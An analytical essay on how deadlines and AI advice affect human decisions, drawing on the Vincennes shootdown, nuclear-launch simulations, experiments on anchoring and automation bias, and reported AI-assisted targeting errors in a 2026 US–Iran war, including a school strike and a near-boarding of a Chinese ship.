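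In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake even though the correct data were already on the ship, so more data would not have prevented the error. On 3 July the cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later the cruiser fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

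The ship had one of the most advanced radar and computer systems in the world. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, recovered the ship's recorded data, which showed the aircraft climbing steadily and sending a civilian identification code. But crew members had told the captain it was an F-14 fighter descending towards the ship.

Several things made the misreading easier. An operator had linked the aircraft with a military code that probably came from another plane on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so the crew had to compare successive altitude figures on a small display. The flight had left late, and the officer who checked the timetable in the dark, noisy control room did not find a match. Once the crew expected an attack, they interpreted later reports to fit that expectation, which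 the investigators called scenario fulfillment.

The captain had less than four minutes between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. He had planned to fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away but waited until it was about 10. The ship also sent radio warnings, which the airliner's crew did not answer. Nobody used the extra minute or so to reread the altitude figures, so the mistake was not corrected.

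In May 1987, a year before the *Vincennes* shot down Flight 655, the captain of the frigate *Stark* made the opposite mistake in the Gulf. He did not defend his ship as an Iraqi aircraft approached, and two missiles killed 37 of his sailors. The captain of the *Vincennes* knew that hesitating could get sailors killed. A rule requiring him to wait longer might have saved Flight 655, but it could have let a real attacker sink his ship.

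### A simulation of the president's decision

Nobody can observe a president deciding whether to answer an attack, so the political scientist Sharon Weiner and the physicist Moritz Kütt built a virtual-reality simulation of that decision. They collected data from September to December 2021, according to *The Nuclear Biscuit*, by Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. (The "biscuit" is the card with the president's launch codes.) The participants were Princeton students and people who worked on policy in Washington.

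Borger, a journalist, tried the simulation. An officer led him from the Oval Office to an underground room, where voices told him that sensors had detected 299 Russian missiles, probably aimed at American missile silos. An estimated 2 million Americans would die. A clock showed 12 minutes and 44 seconds until the United States lost its land-based missiles. His papers listed three options, all nuclear strikes. The smallest would kill 5 to 15 million people and the largest 30 to 45 million.

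He struggled to follow the briefing over a siren, and it took him several minutes to remember that he could order it switched off. He rejected all three options and ordered that a strike be launched only if the first missiles landed, proving that the attack was real.

According to Riles, in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, two-thirds of participants chose to launch nuclear weapons rather than wait, even when they had heard that the information was uncertain or the alarm might be false. Riles does not give the number of participants. Kütt had told Borger in December 2021 that only very few people had decided not to respond. The two descriptions may cover different groups, since Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security mentions one experiment and two controlled observations in its description of the research. More than 100 officials and experts had also tried the simulation at the Munich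 Security Conference in 2020, according to The New European's *The brain and the bomb*, but that was a demonstration.

The two-thirds share of participants who launched is troubling, but it doesn't show how much harm the deadline did. To measure that, some participants would need to make the same decision with an hour or a day to think. We also can't count every launch as a mistake, because the scenario presented the attack as very likely and some people would choose to retaliate after careful thought. Students wearing a headset also know that nobody will die, and they lack a president's advisers and experience.

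A president may not have much relevant experience either. Borger reports that Weiner and Kütt found no evidence that any president except Jimmy Carter had taken part in a realistic drill. Without such drills, a president lacks the practice that Kahneman and Klein thought necessary for trustworthy intuition. Weiner told Borger that some participants seemed to choose an option just to end the experience.

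### The list of options

The options leaders are shown may matter as much as the time they have to decide. Weiner later ran a survey experiment in which some people saw only nuclear options and others also saw a choice not to launch. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* reports that more people declined to launch when the list included that choice. Many of them would apparently otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths. People shown only nuclear options were also free to refuse, but many did not think of it or did not feel able to.

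Other experiments found that the options offered affected people's choices in a scenario about a slow ground war instead of incoming missiles. For *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues surveyed 2,957 Americans. Participants read about a war with Iran and chose between continuing to fight on the ground and a nuclear strike that would end the war sooner. Some were told the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, and others 2 million. When all participants later saw both strikes next to the ground war, the smaller strike gained support, partly from people who had at first rejected nuclear weapons, because it looked better beside the larger one.

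President Truman had more than three months between his first full briefing on the atomic bomb, in April 1945, and the attack on Hiroshima. That was plenty of time, but the memo he read at the briefing gave him no options to choose between. Knight-Boyle points out that it assumed the United States would use the bomb once it was ready, and would use it on Japan.

In *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente recommend printing "do not launch" and "pause and verify" on the same page as the president's strike options. This would take no extra time and would be much easier than changing the number or type of missiles, but its effect on an actual president is unknown.

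### Proposals to give the president more time

In 2018 Congress asked for a study of ways to give the president more time to decide about using nuclear weapons. Chambers, Warden and colleagues carried out the study, *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (2019), at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the US government. They interviewed 33 experts, held a workshop and tested their ideas in two tabletop exercises. They describe many of their conclusions as subjective and say they would have liked to hear more from former political leaders and intelligence officials.

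They considered four approaches:

- gaining time, for example with better sensors or earlier signs that an opponent is preparing to attack
- using the available time better, with trained advisers, a crisis handbook and clearer briefings
- making it less urgent to decide, with forces and communications that would survive an attack
- giving up the option to use nuclear weapons quickly in some or all situations

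Chambers and colleagues supported the first three and rejected the fourth. Their main argument is that an opponent that expects Washington to hesitate is harder to deter, and might use a nuclear weapon in a regional war and consolidate its gains before the United States responds. A president might also want to destroy an enemy's remaining weapons before it could fire them, or to act before an attack destroyed American missiles or cut the president off from the forces. They add that a president can always decline to launch, and that giving up the option would rule it out even in the most extreme circumstances.

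The case against them draws partly on their own findings. They think the most likely reason for a quick nuclear response is an enemy's use of nuclear weapons in a regional war, which would give the president hours or days to decide. They describe American forces as highly survivable, so the United States could still retaliate after losing its silos. They also accept that the United States could not rely on a strike to disarm Russia or China. The strongest remaining reason to decide within minutes is that the United States might lose communications, a risk it could reduce by protecting them better.

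The neuroscientist Moran Cerf told The New European that, if he could change only one thing in the American nuclear launch procedure, he would remove the 15-minute limit. Some strategists want to scrap land-based missiles because a president might feel forced to launch them before an enemy could destroy them. Supporters of the missiles reply that an enemy would have to attack hundreds of silos to destroy them, which makes a surprise attack harder to plan. The two sides mostly disagree about whether a deliberate attack or a mistaken launch is the greater danger. There is too little evidence to estimate either probability well, but better briefings and safer communications would help in both cases.

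### Crises that history leaves out

Historical crises do not consistently favour slow communication, though it is easy to choose examples that do. The *Trent* affair was slow and ended peacefully, while the July 1914 crisis was fast and ended in war. But within days of the American declaration of war in 1812, Britain suspended the trade restrictions that were a main cause of the war, before either government could have known what the other had done. A telegraph cable might have prevented that war. In 1898 Britain and France used the telegraph throughout their confrontation over Fashoda, in what is now South Sudan, and France withdrew. The great powers also had telegraphs during the Moroccan crisis of 1911 and the Balkan wars of 1912 and 1913, and avoided fighting one another.

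The *Trent* affair and July 1914 also differed in many ways besides the speed of communication, so comparing them cannot isolate its effect. Lincoln was already fighting one war and had strong reasons to avoid another. In 1914 alliances drew in one country after another, and some leaders in Vienna wanted a war with Serbia no matter how it replied.

Nuclear false alarms present a different problem, because one that started a war might have left few people to study it. Researchers also disagree about which incidents came close to war. *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making* (Unal, Cournoyer and colleagues, 2022) notes the debate over Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that some historians believe Soviet leaders nearly mistook for preparations for war. Borger writes that the world came within minutes of nuclear war in 1979, but the officers who checked the radars never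 recommended a launch.

The fact that the alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 did not lead to war is weak evidence on its own that the risk was low. If each alarm had carried a one-in-three chance of war, the world would still have had about a 30% chance of getting through all three. Records of what officers did during the alarms suggest that the risk was far lower than that, mainly because the officers had a second source to check and enough time to check it.

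## AI advice under a deadline

The officers who dismissed the 1979 false alarm could check their screens against radars that reported separately. Someone who relies on an AI summary or recommendation often has less to check it against, because the AI has already interpreted the information. If a chatbot reads seven reports and recommends a choice, the user sees only its conclusions unless they open the reports.

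An AI summary can leave more time for judgement. Suppose a council member has ten minutes to decide on a proposal and needs eight to read the reports, leaving two to weigh them. If a summary takes one minute to read, nine are left. The council member can use them to check the summary's main claims and compare the options, or can adopt its conclusion without doing either. A superior who knows how quickly the summary arrives may also ask for a decision sooner. If the council member just adopts the conclusion or has to decide sooner, the AI replaces judgement instead of leaving more time for it.

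### Anchoring and automation bias

Pathologists estimate the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample, partly to find out whether the sample is suitable for a DNA test. Suppose the test needs at least 25%, a pathologist correctly estimates 30%, and an AI program then gives 10%.

A pathologist who enters 10% without looking again shows automation bias. The same bias is at work when a program raises no warning and the user takes its silence to mean that nothing is wrong. If the pathologist looks again but settles on 20% because the program's figure is hard to ignore, this is anchoring, the pull of an earlier number on a later judgement. Either way, the pathologist now wrongly rejects the sample. Researchers often measure the pull as the weight of advice:

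weight = (final − first) / (advice − first) = (20 − 30) / (10 − 30) = 0.5

Moving towards advice can make an estimate more accurate. If two estimates are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best guess is halfway between them, and its typical error is about 30% smaller than either estimate's. Giving the advice a weight of 0.5 is therefore sensible on average, but harmful when the pathologist could have seen that the program had miscounted.

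Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 pathology experts on this task. The experts assessed 20 images alone, then assessed them again two weeks later with an AI program that was highly accurate on only about half of them. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

The program reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without a countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. But in 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, or about 7%, an expert moved from the correct side of the 25% threshold to the wrong side, in line with a wrong prediction. In 29 others, an expert moved from the wrong side to the correct side, in line with a correct prediction. Some of these changes would probably have happened without the program, because such estimates vary from one viewing to the next. Nobody repeated the task without AI,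 so it is unclear how many.

The countdown did not make the harmful reversals more common; there were 19 with it and 19 without. The resulting estimates were further from the truth with the countdown (28 points, compared with 19 points without it), but with so few cases the difference could easily be due to chance.

The countdown raised the weight that experts gave to the program from 0.41 to 0.48. Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as stronger anchoring, but the increase may also have been reasonable, because the experts' own estimates got worse when they hurried and the program's did not. If 0.41 was the right weight without a countdown and the two sets of errors were independent, the experts' larger error would justify a weight of about 0.47. The danger is that hurried experts also gave weight to badly wrong predictions.

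### Ten or thirty minutes with a language model

In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) studied a decision that required more reading and reasoning than estimating a single percentage. They asked 393 people to imagine sitting on the council of a town whose water a company had contaminated. The company offered to deal with the pollution if the town dropped its lawsuits. Participants had to decide whether to accept the offer and explain why in an essay, using seven documents that included a government brochure, a campaign pamphlet and an interview with the company's founder.

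The researchers randomly gave participants either 10 or 30 minutes. They also varied when participants could use a chatbot loaded with all seven documents: in the first third of the time, throughout, in the last third, or never. Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each assessment of whether a source was trustworthy. They lost points for invented facts, repeated arguments and writing errors.

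| Chatbot available | Average score, 10 minutes | Average score, 30 minutes | Gain from extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 0.71 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.22 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 3.91 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 3.01 |

People who had the chatbot from the start wrote the best essays when given 10 minutes and the worst when given 30. This reversal was statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the individual comparisons are less certain. With 10 minutes, the groups that started with the chatbot significantly outperformed only the group that got it at the end. They scored about a point or less above people who never had it, a difference that could be due to chance. Judging from the standard errors, a point is about a third of a standard deviation, so these differences are modest.

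When participants had 30 minutes, no two groups differed significantly in their essay scores. But the two groups that started with the chatbot, taken together, scored about 1.2 points lower than the two that started alone, a gap of nearly three standard errors. Starting with the chatbot therefore probably did lower scores, although combining groups after seeing the results can make a difference look more certain than it is.

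The extra 20 minutes helped people who started alone much more than those who started with the chatbot. Records of what participants did suggest why. Participants with 30 minutes and constant access received an average of 6.7 valid arguments from the chatbot, but their essays contained only 4.4. With the extra time, they found hardly any more arguments without the chatbot, while people who started alone found about two more. Participants with constant access also opened fewer documents while writing (2.4, compared with 3.6 for those without the chatbot).

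Few participants pasted in the chatbot's text, and many used the chatbot only to summarise or clarify the documents. Zhi and colleagues suggest that even this limited use anchored people to their first ideas about what to read and argue. Among participants given 30 minutes, those with constant access to the chatbot could later summarise about two of the seven documents, compared with three for those who never had it. They also judged a source's trustworthiness correctly 34% of the time, compared with 44% for those who never had it.

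When there was enough time, participants who got the chatbot late scored as well as those who worked alone throughout, and their essays were less one-sided. The gap between the number of arguments for and against the offer averaged 3.4, compared with 4.4 for people without the chatbot. Some first wrote only arguments against the offer, then added arguments in favour that also appeared in the chatbot's replies. When the total time was only 10 minutes, late access lasted just over three minutes, and 38% of participants made little or no use of it.

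Participants barely noticed any of this. Their ratings of their own critical thinking afterwards varied only slightly between groups, and only the amount of time made some difference. An organisation would probably learn little about whether a chatbot helps its staff think by asking them.

### How far the essay results apply

The essay score measures how well people used the evidence, which is only part of decision quality. The scoring treated neither accepting nor rejecting the offer as correct. Someone who chose wisely based on one decisive argument would score lower than someone who listed five weak ones. The participants with early access may therefore have made equally good choices while giving fewer reasons.

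Zhi and colleagues recruited participants from Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers, and gave them all the same scenario. The task required no specialist knowledge, and a lawyer who already knows which documents matter in a pollution case may be harder to anchor than someone new to the subject. Real council members, unlike the participants, would also have to live with the consequences of their decision.

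The chatbot used GPT-4o, which current models far surpass. A newer model might find more of the valid arguments and raise the scores of people who start with it, but those people wouldn't necessarily read more of the documents themselves. The chatbot never misrepresented a document in the researchers' tests, so the harm to people who had 30 minutes came from mostly accurate help. The experiment can't show whether early access would still help hurried people if the chatbot were often wrong.

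It also doesn't show how much time is enough. In a pilot without a time limit, people took an average of 20 minutes. If the effect of early access changed steadily between 10 and 30 minutes, it would turn from a benefit into a harm at about 19 minutes. But two time limits aren't enough to tell whether the change is steady, and the turning point would differ for a longer or harder task.

### Advice before or after a first answer

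Earlier experiments used short puzzles with known answers. In Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2023), *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, participants acted as doctors for sick aliens and used logical rules to choose a medicine for each. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time.

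The main experiment had 316 participants. One group saw no advice, another saw it with each puzzle, and a third saw it only after giving their own answer, which they could then change. A fourth group saw a random mixture. Half of the participants had a timer with a recommended limit of one minute per puzzle. An inferior medicine earned half a point.

| Measure | No advice | Advice first | Own answer first |
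|---|---|---|---|
| Score without timer | 66% | 77% | 79% |
| Score with timer | 51% | 74% | 76% |
| Seconds per puzzle without timer | 86 | 76 | 79 |
| Seconds per puzzle with timer | 44 | 41 | 55 |
| Imperfect advice followed without timer | n/a | 41% | 36% |
| Imperfect advice followed with timer | n/a | 59% | 44% |

AI advice prevented most of the loss of accuracy that hurrying usually causes. Scores were 15 points lower with the timer among people without advice, but only 3 points lower among those who had it. However, hurried people who saw the advice first followed 59% of the inferior or wrong recommendations, up from 41%. Their scores fell only slightly because most of the recommendations were good. Following a less accurate AI as readily would have lowered their scores more.

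In another experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timer on and off every five minutes. Once participants had worked with the timer, they stayed fast even when it was off. If this also happens at work, a rushed shift could affect how carefully people check AI advice in the quieter hours that follow.

The effect of a time limit also depends on whether it comes before or after the advice. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) had people answer spatial puzzles and estimate quantities, first alone and then with an AI suggestion, with a separate time limit for each stage. The effect of a shorter first stage depended on the task. People were more likely to follow the AI's suggestion when they had longer to consider it.

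This seems to contradict the idea that hurry makes people depend on AI. A likely explanation is that people who run out of time keep the answer they already have. That is often the AI's answer if the advice came first, but people who have already committed to their own answer need time to abandon it. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found that people who took longer after seeing an AI recommendation changed their beliefs more, but it warns against reading this as cause and effect, because revising an answer itself takes time. The explanation also doesn't fully account for the alien puzzles, where people who answered first also followed imperfect advice somewhat more often when the timer was on.

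### A deceptive assistant

People can rely too heavily on AI even without a tight deadline. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Bassignana and colleagues (2026) asked 917 people questions about online videos on subjects such as the 2025 robbery at the Louvre. Each participant completed three rounds of three questions, with up to 15 minutes per round. Some had an AI assistant that could process the videos. One group's assistant was helpful in the first two rounds, then gave plausible but false answers in the third without warning.

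The researchers recorded whether participants had watched the part of the video that contained the answer. These are the shares of correct answers for the longer videos, which lasted between one and five minutes:

| Assistant | Watched the relevant part | Did not watch it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 50% |
| Helpful | 93% | 85% |
| Deceptive | 81% | About 20% |

People who watched the relevant part of a video did only 8 points better than those who skipped it when the assistant was helpful, but about 60 points better when it was deceptive. The small difference with a helpful assistant might make skipping seem a reasonable way to save time, but participants had no obvious way to tell that the assistant had changed. In the deceptive round, they answered 60% of the questions about longer videos without watching the relevant part. Their confidence stayed at around 4.5 out of 5 with no assistant,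 a helpful one or a deceptive one.

Participants chose whether to watch, so those who did may have been more careful in general. Two rounds of good answers had also given everyone a reason to trust the assistant, and few real assistants switch so suddenly from being reliable to being wrong almost every time. Møller and colleagues did not vary the time limit, so their experiment shows what happens when people don't check, but not how much a deadline would reduce checking.

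Advice can also discourage people from admitting that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice was wrong and participants earned money for being right. This matters under a deadline because saying "I don't know" often leads someone to ask a colleague or request more time. Offering money did make people more willing to withhold judgement, with or without advice, and in one experiment they asked for AI advice much less often when money was at stake.

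### What ambulance crews expect

*From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 American paramedics and emergency medical technicians. Nineteen were worried about AI accuracy and invented answers, and 15 thought AI could add to their mental load or disrupt their work. Four said using it might take too long, especially if they had to check its output against another source. If checking takes as long as working out the answer without AI, the advice saves no time unless the crew skips the check.

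Crews also doubted that an AI system would receive the right information. Nineteen said that details change as they pass from the caller to the dispatcher to the ambulance. One had gone to calls reported as abdominal pain and found patients in cardiac arrest. An AI system that received only the dispatcher's description could quickly recommend the wrong treatment, while the crew could see the patient.

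Nine worried about relying too much on AI and losing skills, particularly among less experienced staff, and nine worried about legal responsibility. One said that if the AI recommends the wrong protocol, "I'm still the one who's, you know, held liable for it."

Crews suggested several uses of AI that would save time without making decisions for them, such as transcribing speech, recording when they gave each treatment, calculating doses and tracking the steps in a protocol. Some also wanted advice on diagnosis. But few had used AI during an emergency, so their answers are better evidence of what they would accept than of how AI would affect patients.

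### The cost of answering first

The most direct remedy for anchoring on AI advice is to record one's own answer before seeing it. In the alien puzzles, this added only 3 seconds per puzzle without a timer (79 instead of 76) but 14 seconds with one (55 instead of 41). With the timer on, people followed 44% of imperfect recommendations when they answered first, instead of 59%, but their scores were only 2 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

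Suppose someone makes 100 such decisions a day under time pressure and gets imperfect advice on 40 of them. Giving their own answer first would take about 23 more minutes and reduce the number of times they follow imperfect advice from about 24 to 18. That is nearly four minutes for each case avoided, which is worthwhile if a mistake could kill a patient but not if it means rewriting an email.

Answering before seeing the AI's advice may add less time when people would examine the case closely anyway. *Who Goes First?* (2022) compared X-ray readers who saw AI findings together with the image to readers who first gave their own diagnosis. According to Swaroop and colleagues, the two groups took about the same time. But they also cite the paper for the drawback that experts who have already worked out an answer may pay less attention to good advice.

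A hospital or company could reserve the extra step of answering first for the cases and people that need it most. Participants in the alien experiment who often followed imperfect advice in the first half usually did so in the second half too, so software could identify them from their earlier answers. On hard puzzles with the timer on, these people scored 70% when they answered first and 55% when they saw the advice first. Those who relied less on the AI scored about the same either way and were usually faster with the advice first. These comparisons come from an exploratory analysis of the group that saw a mixture of formats. That group took 66 seconds per puzzle when answering first and 43 when the advice came first.

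Another approach is to show advice only when the AI is more likely than the person to be right. Swaroop and colleagues cite an experiment by Noti and Chen in which this improved predictions of whether defendants would reoffend. But it requires a good estimate of when the AI is right, and people tended to rely more on advice they saw less often. Swaroop and colleagues found the same side effect when people solved puzzles without a timer, but not when they had one, perhaps because hurried people already relied on the AI so much.

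Answering first also requires enough time to form a worthwhile answer. In the essay experiment, people who worked alone for 20 minutes and then had the chatbot for 10 did as well as any other group and wrote more balanced essays than people who never had it. People who had only ten minutes and waited nearly seven of them for the chatbot scored lowest. When time is that short, it may be better to use the AI from the start and leave a minute to check the claim that matters most to the decision, but none of these experiments tested that.

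## AI-accelerated targeting and intelligence in the 2026 Iran war

An officer who approves a strike with the help of AI can use the time saved to check the information behind a recommendation, or can just accept the recommendation. A council member with a chatbot's summary has the same choice, but a mistake by the officer can kill civilians. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and US forces used AI on a large scale to plan strikes and analyse intelligence. Two serious errors from that war have since become public. US forces struck a school that their records still listed as a military site, and they nearly boarded a Chinese ship after a chatbot misidentified its cargo.

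### How the Maven Smart System works

US forces planned strikes with the Maven Smart System, a program made by Palantir. As Klare (2026) explains in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the system combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. Users can request a list of targets of one type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by importance. For each target, the system can suggest which unit should attack, from which direction and with which weapons. After a strike, it can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

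The project began in 2017 with a much narrower task, searching drone footage for possible militant hideouts. In late 2024 the system gained a language model, Anthropic's Claude, which scans and summarises documents. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic for refusing to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and has recruited OpenAI and other companies to replace it.

Maven condenses hours or days of planning into minutes, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March that commanders could now use a single tool instead of eight or nine systems. Much of the saving therefore seems to come from spending less time searching for data, moving it between systems and matching weapons to targets, which does not make the underlying observations any more recent.

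Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said that AI tools help leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". This is the usual OODA argument for speed. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, US doctrine leaves the decision to strike to military commanders, who must distinguish military sites from civilian ones. Klare writes that officers are supposed to review every target before anyone orders a strike.

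### A thousand targets in a day

Critics often quote two figures to show how little time this review must take: about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war, and a goal of 1,000 decisions an hour.

The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. US forces did not necessarily approve or strike all of them. The White House later said that US forces had struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

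The hourly figure predates the war. *Building the Tech Coalition*, Emelia Probasco's 2024 report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its use of Maven through exercises. The corps wanted to be able to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. This was a goal, so it does not show how fast anyone worked in Iran.

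The table shows how much time these figures allow per decision, for one person working without a break and for a hypothetical staff of 50 on duty around the clock who divide the targets.

| Pace | One person | 50 people in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 an hour | 3.6 seconds | 3 minutes |
| 1,000 a day | 86 seconds | 72 minutes |
| 13,000 in 38 days | 4.2 minutes | 3.5 hours |

Even the larger figures leave out work done before the war. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, which draws on The Washington Post, reports that officials had been developing potential targets in Iran for several years and added hundreds in the weeks before the attack. Albergotti writes that reviewers would also have looked over the targets in the final 24 to 48 hours. If 50 people had spent 48 hours reviewing 1,000 targets, they would have averaged 2.4 person-hours per target.

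But dividing the work speeds up only the stages that many people can do at once. If a single commander had to approve all 1,000 targets within the day, he or she would have an average of 86 seconds for each, however many analysts had prepared them. An average also hides differences between targets, since staff may study an airfield for years and a truck for ten minutes. The arithmetic alone can't show whether the reviews were careful.

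### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The building had once been part of a military base, and US records still classified it as a naval facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

According to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarises, an American intelligence analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, so commanders never saw the note. Staff reviewed the building several more times without updating the database. The New York Times reported that the images they used were seven years old.

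The same database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and Congress's audit office pointed out long-standing problems in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it.

The strike shows why latency and the age of information need separate measures. Maven could retrieve the building's entry almost at once, but the entry described a base that was no longer there. The analyst's correct observation had still not reached decision-makers more than six years later. Faster planning software could not have helped with either problem.

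Other sources could have revealed the mistake. Albergotti reports that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and that Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. But someone who looked only at an old image would have had little reason to search further.

#### What part AI played

Early accounts mostly cleared AI. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who had gathered the intelligence and built the target lists. They said the compound would have been a "deliberate" target, chosen well in advance, whereas the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets.

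Later reports described a larger role for AI. In September, Bloomberg reported on the Pentagon's unpublished review, citing officials involved in it. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter, relays the investigators' finding that overreliance on AI contributed to the strike, along with flawed intelligence, outdated images and staff cuts. Its headline blames only AI, which goes further than the findings. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision.

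All of these accounts could be true. People may have left the wrong entry in the database, Maven may have put it on a list, and an officer may have approved it because the list seemed reliable. It is not known whether staff would have checked the building more closely if they had planned the strike without Maven, or whether anyone carried out target vetting, an optional check on the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

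More time for the final approval might not have saved the school unless the officer had used it to consult another source. The building was a fixed target, so staff could have checked it at any time in the months before the war without delaying the attack.

#### The death toll and the inquiry

Reported death tolls from the school strike differ. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes. Egypt Independent cites Iranian state media's count of 182, made up of 168 children and 14 adults. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) gave at least 165 deaths in March, and Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* gave at least 175. Bloomberg counted at least 123 children. Some of these figures are minimums and don't contradict the higher ones, but the UN's total is lower than the Iranian count of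 children alone.

The UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The US military opened a formal investigation in March, and the findings reached Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, in April. An official said the process was then delayed because the failures went back years and needed further examination. The inquiry was still unpublished in late October.

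#### Checking the intelligence again

Central Command has since tightened its procedures and now uses AI more to verify the intelligence behind its targets, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Some targeting experts also want software to check targets against public services such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to examine.

A calculation with invented numbers suggests that this could take little time. Suppose 10 entries in a list of 1,000 are dangerously out of date. A program catches 9 of them, misses one, and mistakenly flags 5% of the other 990, so people have to examine about 59 sites. At 20 minutes each, ten analysts could finish in two hours.

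The program would need a source that doesn't share the database's errors. If it compared the school's entry with the old photograph the entry was based on, the two would agree. Two missile sensors that rely on one computer have the same problem. A map can also be wrong or omit a building, so finding no school on it should not count as proof that a site is military.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

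A chatbot drew the wrong conclusion from intelligence about the Chinese ship, though the intelligence itself may have been up to date. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident for CNN in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four anonymous sources.

During the war with Iran in the spring, an analyst in US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the conclusion into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

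Commanders began preparing an interception. Two sources told CNN that armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two said that military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the planned operation, officials looked more closely at the intelligence behind the report, discovered that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the boarding. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

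The report's standard format probably made the error harder to notice. Readers know to check a chatbot's answer when they see it in a chat window, but when it looks like any other intelligence report, they may assume an analyst has already weighed the evidence. The AI saved time in reaching the conclusion and writing it up, but neither step included an independent check.

As with missile alarms, the claim also deserved suspicion because it was unlikely to begin with. Suppose one in 1,000 of the ships that analysts ask about carries nuclear components, and a chatbot classifies 95% of cargoes correctly. Only about 2% of its reports of nuclear components will be right. The analyst may have had other reasons to suspect this ship, which would raise the odds, but boarding a Chinese vessel by force also called for much stronger evidence than usual.

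Officials had a chance to catch the mistake partly because aircraft and boarding teams take time to get into position. They could have had less time if a missile had already been aimed at the ship. It is not known whether a rule required the closer look or someone simply became suspicious. A required check would probably catch the next error of this kind, but the US military can't count on someone becoming suspicious in time. The Soviet Union was also lucky in 1983 that Petrov distrusted a missile warning.

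The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before and the services have no common rules for catching them. The other published accounts repeat CNN's reporting, so they don't independently confirm it. One source said the report "almost started a war", but that is a judgement about what China would have done. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment.

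### The case for faster targeting

Supporters of Maven argue that it improves coordination as well as speed. Staff who copy a location from one system to another can copy it wrongly or miss an update. The crew of the *Vincennes* had to work out from figures on a small separate display whether an airliner was climbing, and a system that put everything important on one screen might have helped them.

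The system also needs fewer people. Probasco reported that about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps could match the targeting work of more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In principle, this frees hundreds of analysts to check old intelligence. But a commander can instead cut those jobs, which leaves fewer people who might notice a mistake.

Acting late also carries risks. If a missile launcher drives away before planners finish, the strike may hit an empty field, as in the example of Blue's guns, or, worse, people who have arrived since. Against such targets, faster planning lets the strike rely on newer information and gives the enemy less chance to fire again. This is the best argument for speed, but it applies much less to a building that has stood in the same place for years.

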